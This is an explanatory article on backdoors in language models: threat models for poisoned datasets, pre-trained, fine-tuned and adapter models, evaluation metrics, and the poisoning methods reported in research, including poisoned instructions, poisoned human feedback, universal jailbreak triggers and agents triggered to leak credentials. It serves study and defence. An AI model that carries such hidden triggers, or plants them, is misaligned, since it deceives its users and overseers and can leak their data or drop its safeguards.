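# Backdoors in Language Models: Poisoned Datasets, Poisoned Pre-trained Models and Released Fine-tuned Models

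## What is a backdoor in a language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. This pattern is called the trigger, and the behaviour the attacker wants it to cause is called the target behaviour. On all other input the model works as its users expect, so they have little reason to suspect a backdoor. A backdoor is also called a "trojan", and some researchers call a model with a backdoor a "sleeper agent".

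*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A developer trains a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts a short, odd phrase in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes the answers to those questions to match the user's suggestion. After training, the model still answers "Lima" when a user guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, but it answers "Quito" if the question opens with the odd phrase.

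A trigger can be a phrase, but attackers have also used rare words, whole sentences, grammatical structures, literary styles and conditions such as the user's country. Target behaviours vary too. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous medical advice or mislabel the sentiment of a text. When the model is an agent, which can run commands and use tools, the target behaviour can be an action, such as sending a file of passwords to a stranger.

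The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

### From web text to a working product

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the weights, and several organisations usually take part in it before anyone uses the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces where each organisation depends on people it doesn't know.

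In the first stage, pre-training, the developer collects text from the web and trains the model to predict it, which produces a general-purpose pre-trained model. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that the right amount of training text for a model with 520 billion weights is 11 trillion tokens. Nobody reads that much text, and anyone who can publish a web page, or buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still links to, can try to get text into the training data.

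Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good responses. Preference training uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that score well or complete a task. This stage uses far less data than pre-training, and the data is more carefully made, but much of it still comes from outside the developer, often from many paid or volunteer contributors.

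The developer then releases the model, either as a service that others query over the internet or as a file of weights that anyone can download. Other developers can train the downloaded model further for their own task or field, and the result is called a fine-tuned model. Companies routinely do this. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Cursor started with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and put it through more pre-training, a short supervised phase and large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes another developer's model controls the further training but trusts the starting weights. The developer may also download an adapter, a small set of weights that is shared separately and added to a base model.

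Before deployment there is often one more step, which changes the weights without any training:

- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory.
- Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Outsiders can therefore supply text, example answers, preference judgements, whole models, adapters and models to merge. The victim is whoever unknowingly trains on the poisoned data or uses the poisoned model. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by whether the attacker releases a dataset, a pre-trained model or a fine-tuned model. Outsiders also supply much of the input to a running model, which is how the trigger reaches it.

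### Neighbouring attacks

People often mention backdoors together with jailbreaks and prompt injection, which need no access to training. In a jailbreak, the user of a finished model finds an existing weakness and words a request to get around the restrictions on the model's output. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness in advance and chooses what will trigger it. An attacker can combine the two by planting a trigger that makes the model drop all restrictions, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as a universal jailbreak.

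Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its working material in one stream of text. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and a model that reads the page may follow the instruction. A backdoored agent can look much the same from outside. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the trigger was a comment in a code file that the agent opened while working. But the comment contained no instruction for a clean model to follow, and a filter for suspicious commands would have found none in the file, because the link between the comment and the theft of credentials was in the agent's weights.

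Not all data poisoning involves a trigger. Some attackers only want to make a model perform worse overall, as in early attacks on spam filters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, standard performance measures usually expose this kind of attack because the damage is widespread. Others try to change the model's answers to a few particular inputs. A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker can later add the trigger to almost any input.

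Finally, a model file can contain malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with weights from tampering with code, which can make a victim's computer run the attacker's program when it loads the model. Malware scanners are a sensible first defence against malicious code, but they are of little use against a backdoor, which consists of numbers that look like any other weights.

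### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger and to show the target behaviour with it. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, so the two aims can be written as a sum of two losses. In a lightly simplified form of the expression that Mahmoud and colleagues use, the attacker looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

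$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average loss on ordinary inputs paired with their proper outputs. The second is the average loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen output. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

An attacker who trains the model can choose $\lambda$ freely. If the attacker only supplies data, the victim minimises the loss, and the poison rate $p$, the share of training examples that are poisoned, sets $\lambda$. The victim's average loss is $(1-p)$ times the clean term plus $p$ times the triggered term, which is equivalent to using $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. At a poison rate of 1%, $\lambda$ is about 0.01.

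Such a small weight can be enough because the two terms hardly conflict. If the trigger never occurs in the clean data, how the model responds to it has almost no effect on the clean loss. Gu and colleagues imagine two networks side by side, one doing the advertised job and the other only detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the victim has fixed the architecture, but training can find weights for the single network that do both jobs.

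Some direct evidence of this overruling comes from text models. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) backdoored BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for classification, with a whole sentence as the trigger. They looked at the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word contributes to the result. When a review contained the trigger sentence, nearly all of the attention in the last layer went to that sentence. The same sentence had no such effect in a clean model.

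### Why good benchmark scores do not reveal it

A benchmark consists of ordinary inputs, so it measures only the first term of the sum, which the attacker has deliberately kept low. Gu and colleagues include this in their definition of the attack. They assume that the customer tests the model on private data and rejects it if its accuracy is below a target, and they require the backdoored model to pass. Omar (2023) concludes in the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* that accuracy on held-out data cannot, on its own, detect a backdoor.

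*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents with a backdoor that leaks user data. The target behaviour appeared on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%.

A bad score can still be a warning. The largest model that Zhan and colleagues backdoored solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, before they added the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A buyer who knew the original model's score would have noticed the drop. Checking scores may therefore catch a careless attacker, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

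A tester guessing at random would be very unlikely to hit on the exact trigger. The model Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the odd phrase in the example of the capitals is four tokens long, so there are about six billion billion possible sequences of that length. The true odds are better than this suggests, since Microsoft found that backdoors often respond to incomplete or garbled versions of their triggers, and in some models to a single token. But a benchmark does not search for triggers, and a tester who did stumble on one would also have to recognise the odd output as a sign of a backdoor.

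### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, or clean, inputs that the model gets right. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats ASR as a measure of the backdoor's strength and clean accuracy as a measure of its stealth. Zhan and colleagues define the false triggering rate as the share of clean inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour.

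Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative has a backdoor whose target behaviour is the label "positive". A tester has 1,000 clean reviews, half of them negative, and another 1,000 negative reviews with the trigger added. The tester also has a second classifier for comparison, trained in the same way on unpoisoned data.

| Test | Backdoored model | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|
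| 1,000 clean reviews: correct labels | 930 (93.0%) | 934 (93.4%) |
| 500 negative reviews among them: labelled positive | 35 (7.0%) | 33 (6.6%) |
| 1,000 triggered negative reviews: labelled positive | 960 (96.0%) | 62 (6.2%) |

Clean accuracy differs by four reviews in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The ASR is 96%. These figures are illustrative but close to a real case. When Yang and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews, clean accuracy was 93.46% without the backdoor and 93.41% with it, and the backdoor raised the share of triggered reviews that received the target label from 6.21% to 95.97%.

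The triggered reviews in the example are all negative because any competent classifier would label positive reviews "positive" anyway, and the ASR would count those correct answers as successful attacks. The false triggering rate has the same problem if it is measured over all 1,000 clean reviews. The backdoored model gives the target label to 500 of them, but this 50% rate is meaningless because it includes positive reviews that were labelled correctly. Counting only the negative reviews brings the rate down to 7%, and most of that is ordinary error, since the unpoisoned model's rate is 6.6%. *Under the Skin* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, similarly reports an "ASR" near 50% on clean film reviews and explains that half of the reviews really do carry the target label.

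The false triggering rate is easier to interpret when a clean model would practically never show the target behaviour, such as sending off a password file. Zhan and colleagues found no false triggers in 100 clean inputs, though a true rate of up to about 3% could produce that result. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports rates between 0.8% and 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. Even at 0.3%, a service that handles a million queries a day would have about 3,000 accidental activations, so the rate matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

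The term also has an older meaning. Yang and colleagues introduced a "false triggered rate" to measure how often inputs that contain only part of the trigger set off the backdoor. Two fragments of their trigger sentence, both of which a reviewer might naturally write, did so more than 92% of the time.

### Comparing with an unpoisoned model

Comparing with an unpoisoned model changes little in the film-review example, since 6% is small beside 96%, but it changes a great deal for other triggers. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT separately on clean and poisoned versions of SST-2, a standard set of short film reviews, and gave both models the same triggered test inputs.

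| Trigger | ASR, unpoisoned model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Style of poetry | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Style of song lyrics | 85.34% | 91.49% | 6.15 |

All four attacks have an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. But a model with no backdoor also mislabels 85% of the reviews after a program rewrites them as song lyrics, so the backdoor can account for very little of the result. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the backdoored model's rate and the clean model's rate instead.

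They give two reasons why rewriting alone has this effect. Some of the rewritten text is so unlike the training data that the model fails on it, and they put about a fifth of the poetry-style test set in this group. In other cases the rewriting changes the review's meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. Cui and colleagues raised a similar concern after measuring how close triggered texts stay to the originals in meaning. On SST-2 the similarity score was about 93 out of 100 for an inserted word, 66 for a changed sentence structure and 59 for a changed style.

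If an unpoisoned model already gives the target label 85% of the time, a backdoor can raise that rate by at most 15 percentage points, however firmly the model has learned the trigger. A small difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish a backdoor from ordinary error, but the backdoor may still be strong.

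## What separates the three scenarios?

An attacker can deliver a backdoor as data or as a model, and this choice affects what the victim can see and do afterwards. Cui and colleagues distinguish three releases: a task dataset, a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned model. Each comes with assumptions about what is available to the attacker.

| | Dataset | Pre-trained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
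| Does the attacker have the task data? | Yes | No, only general text without labels | Yes, or similar data for the same task |
| Does the attacker have the victim's model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the attacker control training? | No | Yes, until release | Yes, until release |
| What does the victim do next? | Trains a model on the data | Fine-tunes the model for a task of the victim's choice | Deploys the model, or fine-tunes it again |
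| What can the victim inspect? | Every example, and the model that results | The weights and outputs, but not the attacker's data | The weights and outputs, but not the attacker's data |

A "yes" in the table means that an attacker may have that kind of access, but some attacks need less. Cui and colleagues list one attack on fine-tuned models that uses only general text. An attacker who holds the weights may not even need to train the model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed this with image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They found internal units that the classifier could lose without much harm, changed the weights so that these units responded strongly to the trigger, and connected them to the target label. The edited models gave the target label for at least 96% of triggered images, and their accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points.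 They needed some sample images, but not the original training set.

### Why the distinction matters for comparisons

Cui and colleagues criticize earlier papers for mixing up these settings. Suppose one attack only adds examples to a dataset, while another rewrites the training procedure, and both reach an attack success rate of 100%. The equal scores don't show that the dataset attack needed much less access. Timing causes a similar problem. One paper may test the model as soon as the attacker has finished with it, and another only after the victim has fine-tuned it, which may weaken the backdoor.

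In some tests of released models, the attacker and the victim trained on the same dataset, one after the other. Cui and colleagues also call this unrealistic, since a victim who fine-tunes a downloaded model normally uses private data.

The other habit, found in some papers on poisoned pre-trained models, is to report only the trigger that worked best. Attackers of these models usually plant several triggers without knowing which label each will produce, because the labels don't exist until the victim picks a task. If six triggers have success rates of 95%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, such a paper would report 95%, although the average is 38% and an attacker who can't run the victim's model on a whole test set doesn't know which trigger to use. Cui and colleagues therefore feed each trigger to the fine-tuned model once, take the resulting label as that trigger's target, and average over the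 triggers that lead to the label they are testing.

### A different test for each release

An attacker who releases a poisoned dataset risks the victim inspecting it. A higher poison rate usually makes the backdoor stronger but also leaves more poisoned examples to find. An ASR measured at only one poison rate is therefore not very informative. Cui and colleagues test with 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training examples poisoned, and include an unpoisoned dataset for comparison.

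They also report label consistency, which is whether the poisoned examples carry their correct labels. Suppose a film-review classifier's target label is "positive". The attacker can put the trigger in a negative review and label it "positive", but a careful reader may notice the wrong label. The attacker can instead put the trigger in a review that really is positive, so the label is correct. This is harder to spot, but the model also learns the trigger less well because it can already predict the label from the review's other words.

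When the attacker releases a model, the victim never sees the poisoned examples, so neither figure matters much and the attacker can use whatever poison rate and labels work best. The main test of a backdoor in a pre-trained model is whether it works on tasks that the attacker did not foresee. Cui and colleagues fine-tune each poisoned model on clean data for several tasks, such as sentiment analysis, topic classification and spam detection, and measure the ASR on each.

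A fine-tuned model needs two tests because some users deploy it unchanged and others adapt it. For the first group, the tester measures the attack success rate of the released model. For the second, the tester plants the backdoor with one dataset and then fine-tunes the model on clean data from another dataset in the same field. Cui and colleagues did this with short and long film reviews, using each in turn as the clean dataset. Several backdoors that survived clean tuning on the short reviews largely disappeared after clean tuning on the long ones.

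### Does the triggered text look normal?

ASR and clean accuracy don't measure whether anyone would notice the trigger. Cui and colleagues add two measures of stealth and one of what they call validity.

The first measure of stealth is the change in perplexity when the attacker adds the trigger. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

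$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens. The other measure of stealth is the change in the number of grammar errors that a rule-based checker finds.

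Validity measures how well a text keeps its meaning when the trigger is added. A separate model turns the original and triggered versions into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists is the validity score. A change of meaning can inflate the ASR, as it did for the rewritten reviews that Shen and colleagues tested. Cui and colleagues add that it can also defeat the attacker's purpose. For example, an attacker who wants to get hostile film reviews past a filter would undermine the hostile message by using a sentence of praise for the film as the trigger.

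On SST-2, the set of short film reviews, these were the results for four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity of meaning (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted rare word | +413 | +0.74 | 93 |
| Inserted sentence | −142 | +0.04 | 84 |
| Changed sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66 |
| Changed style | +228 | −2.61 | 59 |

No trigger is best on every measure. The rare word barely changes the meaning but is very noticeable. Two of the triggers make the text less surprising than the original, which is plausible for an inserted sentence because a run of ordinary words lowers the average surprise.

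The change in perplexity also depends heavily on the length of the text. The rare word raised perplexity by 1,374 in a hate-speech dataset whose texts average 14 words, but by only 18 in news items that average 38. This is partly because perplexity is averaged over tokens, so one unlikely token has more effect in a short text. If a text has a perplexity of 200, adding a token with a probability of one in a million raises it to about 306 when the text has 19 tokens, but to about 249 when it has 38. A perplexity change measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how visible the same trigger would be in another.

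These scores are averages over individual texts, but a victim who has the whole dataset can also compare texts with each other. At a poison rate of 10%, nearly 700 of the 6,920 training reviews in SST-2 would contain the same inserted sentence, so a search for repeated sentences would find it at once, even though it looks like the stealthiest trigger in the table. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity and grammar errors are incomplete measures of stealth and that meaning is even harder to score.

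### Do the attacker's powers rise in order?

The older *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) also describes three scenarios, in which the victim uses someone else's dataset, training platform or model. Cui and colleagues have no separate category for the training platform. In that scenario, the victim sends clean data and a training plan to a cloud service, which secretly changes them before training the model. The service cannot change the model's architecture, because the victim would notice.

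Li and colleagues argue that the attacker's powers grow from dataset to platform to model, while the defender's shrink. A dataset attacker controls only the training data. A malicious platform also controls the training process, and a model supplier controls the architecture as well. The defender controls everything in the dataset scenario, but loses control of the training data and the training process in the platform scenario. The defender loses more in the model scenario only if the supplier withholds the weights, because a victim who downloads them can modify the model just as a platform's customer can.

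According to Li and colleagues, this order means that attacks designed for an earlier setting also work in later ones, and defences designed for a later setting also work in earlier ones.

In the taxonomy of Cui and colleagues, the three attackers can't be fully ranked by power. Someone who releases a fine-tuned model can have the task data, the model and control of training, which is everything the other two have between them. But a dataset attacker has the task data without the model, and a pre-trained-model attacker has the model without the task data, so neither is simply more powerful. For example, an attacker who has poisoned a set of film reviews can train a classifier on them and publish it, but the same reviews are not much help in attacking a general-purpose model whose eventual task is unknown.

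Greater access to the model doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed. A dataset attacker has no access to the model, but the victim trains directly on the poisoned data. The supplier of a pre-trained model has far more technical control, but the backdoor has to survive further training by a stranger, for a task the attacker doesn't know.

The order holds up better for the defender than for the attacker. A victim with a dataset can clean it, control the training and test the result. A victim with a pre-trained model never sees the attacker's data but controls the last round of training, and one who deploys a fine-tuned model unchanged controls no training at all. If that last victim fine-tunes the model instead, their position is nearly the same as in the pre-trained case. The rule about defences also holds in general. Cui and colleagues note that a filter on incoming text can work in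 all three scenarios, whereas removing poisoned examples before training helps only when the victim has the dataset.

### Cases that the division does not settle

The type of release is supposed to determine both what the attacker can access and what the victim does next, but some attacks fit one type by the attacker's access and another by the victim's next step. RIPPLe, an early attack, alters a pre-trained model with a particular task in mind and expects the victim to fine-tune it. Cui and colleagues group it with attacks on fine-tuned models, which fits the attacker's knowledge of the task. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, group it with attacks on pre-trained models, which fits the victim's fine-tuning. Both choices are reasonable, but average results for "pre-trained models" in the two papers would cover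 different sets of attacks.

**Web text.** Someone who plants text on the web has not released a dataset in Cui and colleagues' sense. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only alter a fixed number of training examples. If those examples are web pages, the attacker has no task data, no model and no control of training, which is less access than any column of the table allows. The developer could in principle inspect the text, but there is far too much to read. A fair test would have to vary the amount of poison, as for a dataset. Because post-training follows, it would also have to check whether the backdoor survives, as for a pre-trained model.

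An attacker can poison a fine-tuning dataset in the same indirect way. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied developers who record a strong "teacher" agent's actions as it browses websites, then train a cheaper agent on the recordings. The attacker controls only a web page, which contains a trigger and a hidden instruction. When the teacher obeys the instruction, the developer records the trigger together with a harmful action, and so creates a poisoned dataset without a malicious data supplier. In one experiment, this produced 1,242 poisoned recordings out of about 54,000.

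*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for blurring who does what, and distinguishes between the data provider, the model's owner and its users. In its setting, the provider is the attacker, and the owner is a victim who unknowingly trains and deploys a poisoned model. If the owner also publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them becomes a victim too. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) treats downloading such a model as equivalent in effect to downloading the poisoned data and training on it.

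An attacker can poison a dataset that an honest developer then uses to fine-tune and release a model. This combination of a dataset attacker and a fine-tuned-model victim has no column of its own. The effect on the model may be the same, but the downloader is worse off than the developer, who could at least inspect the data. The attacker is also weaker than one who trains a malicious model, because they could not adjust the training to make the backdoor last. Since the developer may not know about the backdoor, their good reputation is limited evidence that the model is clean.

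A general-purpose chat model works as soon as the user downloads it. BERT, the standard example of a pre-trained model in Cui and colleagues' work, is just as general but cannot classify anything until somebody fine-tunes it. Boisvert and colleagues use chat models from the Qwen and Llama families as the "base models" that a developer fine-tunes, but another user might deploy the same files unchanged.

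This helps the attacker because a chat model already writes text and can call tools, so the attacker can choose the target behaviour in advance instead of waiting to see which labels the victim will use. Such a model needs direct testing as well as clean tuning on several tasks. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid the classification problem by separately recording the stage of fine-tuning at which an attack or defence takes place and whether the model had already been through safety training. This seems the better approach for current models.

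An adapter is close to a fine-tuned model, except that its supplier provides only a small share of the weights. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, assumes an attacker who controls the adapter's data and training but cannot change the base model, which users can check against a published fingerprint of the file. The user can examine the adapter and the base model but not the training data. The attacker may not have the original training data either. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), the attacker takes someone else's published adapter, adds a backdoor using only public information, and redistributes it.

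Unlike the victim of a complete poisoned model, the victim of a poisoned adapter has a trusted version to compare it with. Running the base model with and without the adapter shows what the adapter changes. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) builds a defence on this comparison. The comparison depends on the base model being clean, and a matching fingerprint shows only that the user has the same base model file as everyone else.

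Sometimes the supplier keeps the model behind an API, and customers send it text and read its replies. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who offers a backdoored model this way, partly to make it harder to defend against. The paper sorts defences by whether the defender can see the weights, only the output probabilities, or only the text. A user who sees only text can still test the model and filter its inputs, but cannot compare weights, prune the model or repair it. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API on somebody else's dataset can read every training example, but still never sees the weights.

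Li and colleagues assume that a model supplier cannot interfere with the model once it is in use. That is reasonable for a downloaded file, but a supplier who runs the service can replace the model at any time, including after a customer has tested it. Such a supplier doesn't need a backdoor in the weights, because a few lines of ordinary code could detect the trigger and change the reply.

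## How does a poisoned fine-tuning dataset plant a backdoor?

The attacker only has to poison a dataset and release it. The victim then creates the backdoor by picking a model and training it on the data in the ordinary way. This works because the trigger is the easiest feature in the data for predicting the attacker's chosen label.

SST-2, the set of short film reviews, has 6,920 training sentences, so poison rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% correspond to 69, 346, 692 and 1,384 sentences. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label any review containing the trigger "positive" and chooses a poison rate of 1%. They take 69 negative reviews, add the trigger to each, change the labels to "positive" and publish the dataset.

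Early in the victim's training, the model learns that words such as "dull" go with negative reviews, so it gets most of the 69 poisoned sentences wrong. Each error adds to the loss. The model could reduce the loss by memorising 69 exceptions, but one rule, that the trigger means "positive", corrects all the errors at once. The other 6,851 sentences don't contradict this rule, because none of them contains the trigger.

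Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, work through the mathematics for a very simple classifier that only counts words. Each word has a weight $w_i$ and occurs $x_i$ times in the review, and the probability that the review is positive is

$$p = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots),$$

where the function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the classifier trains on a review labelled "positive", the weight of the trigger rises in proportion to $x_T(1-p)$, where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger occurs. The rise is therefore largest when the rest of the review looks negative.

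This explains why wrong labels make stronger poison. If the attacker adds the trigger to a harsh review that the classifier gives a 5% chance of being positive, and relabels it as positive, the trigger's weight rises in proportion to 0.95. If the attacker adds the trigger to a glowing review that already scores 95%, the weight rises in proportion to 0.05, so one relabelled review raises it as much as 19 correctly labelled ones. Training on relabelled reviews also keeps increasing the weight until the trigger outweighs the negative words around it, as it must when the attacker later uses the backdoor.

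### The early experiments on classifiers

In 2022, the typical victim in this research was a developer who trained BERT to sort texts into a few categories. Cui and colleagues poisoned three datasets for such a victim, using four types of trigger: inserted words, inserted sentences, unusual sentence structures and distinctive styles, such as Biblical English. They also scored how stealthy each type was.

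They combined each family with three ways of choosing which examples to poison. "Dirty-label" poison uses texts from other categories, so every label is wrong. "Clean-label" poison uses texts that already have the target label. "Mixed-label" poison uses texts picked at random, so on SST-2 about half of the labels are wrong.

Most of the attacks reached nearly 100% ASR once the poison rate reached 10%, and clean accuracy stayed high. Lower rates often gave weak backdoors, and clean labels were less effective than dirty or mixed ones. At the same poison rate, the inserted sentence usually worked best. The model only has to recognise the inserted text, which is identical in every example. A style or structure looks different in each sentence, so the model has to learn a more general pattern from the same number of examples.

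For comparison, Cui and colleagues removed every poisoned example from the SST-2 training data, which had a 10% poison rate and mixed labels, before training. Triggered texts still counted as successful attacks about 20% of the time, which inflates the reported success rates.

| Trigger | ASR, poisoned data | ASR, poison removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 100% | 12.28% | 87.72 |
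| Inserted sentence | 100% | 15.35% | 84.65 |
| Syntax | 86.08% | 32.46% | 53.62 |
| Style | 77.30% | 29.02% | 48.28 |

The inflation is smaller on the news items, which have four categories. The model trained without poison gave the target label to at most about 5% of triggered texts there. With only two categories, as in SST-2, every mistake on a negative review counts as a success for the attacker.

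These experiments don't establish whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset. Cui and colleagues varied the poison rate within datasets of fixed size, so the number and the share always rose together. A rate of 10% means 692 examples in SST-2 but 10,800 in the news dataset.

### Poisoned instructions

Developers now more often fine-tune generative models, which write answers instead of picking a category. They train these models on instructions paired with good responses. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the pairs come from existing datasets, human writers and other language models, and the risk of poisoning is greatest with human-annotated or open-source data.

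One model trained this way can do many tasks, so poisoned data for a few tasks might affect the rest. Wan and colleagues tested this with T5, an older model from Google. They trained it on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, and poisoned five of the ten. The trigger was the name of a fictional spy. They inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the model had never trained on. With 100 dirty-label examples, a version with 3 billion weights labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive. With 100 clean-label examples it labelled 55.6% as positive, and with 400 it labelled 77.6% as positive.

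Unlike a meaningless word, a name is a trigger that innocent users type, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything to the finished model. Anyone who asks the model to judge a hostile comment about the spy gets the wrong answer.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. They trained it on 756 tasks, poisoned a random selection of between 2 and 72 of them, and gave the poisoned examples an output that only repeated the name. On new tasks, the poisoned model's answers to inputs with the name averaged two characters, against 27 for an unpoisoned model. The attack was much more effective when the poisoned examples were spread over more tasks. When the researchers put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, the name lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. When they spread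 the same number over 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. Limiting how many tasks any one contributor can supply may therefore give some protection, at least against this kind of attack.

The trigger can also be the instruction. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) kept the texts and correct labels of four classification datasets and replaced only the instruction in a small share of the examples, as little as 1% in some cases. ChatGPT wrote the replacements, which were plausible instructions for the task. On average across the four datasets, the attack success rate was 95% for the rewritten instructions, compared with 46% for an unusual sentence structure and 17% for a rare word in the text.

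The low figures for the older triggers are a reason not to generalize from Cui and colleagues' near-perfect scores, which required more poisoned data and, for the strongest results, wrong labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that the instruction attack works better because these models pay more attention to instructions than to the text they apply to. That can't be the whole explanation, because putting rare words into the instruction instead of the text raised the ASR only from 17% to 23%. Replacing the entire instruction also gives the model a much larger and more consistent difference to learn from.

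An attacker can use this backdoor only if they control the instruction when the model is running. A chatbot user does, but someone trying to get a hateful post past an automated filter usually doesn't, because the platform writes the instruction and the user supplies only the post.

### Poisoned human feedback

Preference training gives the attacker less direct control. The developer uses annotators' choices between two responses to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning to write responses that get high rewards.

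Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume that the attacker is one of the annotators. The attacker writes harmful requests that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful of the two responses as better. The attacker wants the trained model to comply with any harmful request containing the trigger, including requests on subjects absent from the poisoned data.

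The reward model is easy to corrupt. In tests with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data (212 conversations) lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, so it scored the harmful response higher more than half the time. At 4%, accuracy was about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even at a 10% poison rate. The choice of trigger made little difference, and poisoning the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones.

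Getting the backdoor into the language model was much harder and took a poison rate of around 5%, or about 2,100 conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker writes the text that the model learns to produce. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can influence only the prompts and, by corrupting the reward model, the scores. The backdoor can form only if the model happens to write harmful responses to prompts containing the trigger and is rewarded for them.

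The 5% figure also depends on the developer using the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. Using fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would remove the attacker's remaining influence on that stage. But Rando and Tramèr needed less poisoned data when they trained for longer or when the attack targeted only one harmful subject.

### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

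*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes a fine-tuning experiment that settles the question that the work on classifiers left open. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on three kinds of example: ordinary questions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and had harmful answers. They varied the number of poisoned examples and the total dataset size separately.

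A given number of poisoned examples produced about the same attack success rate (ASR) whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with a harmless target behaviour, switching from English to German. The ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. The same paper reports a similar pattern in pre-training.

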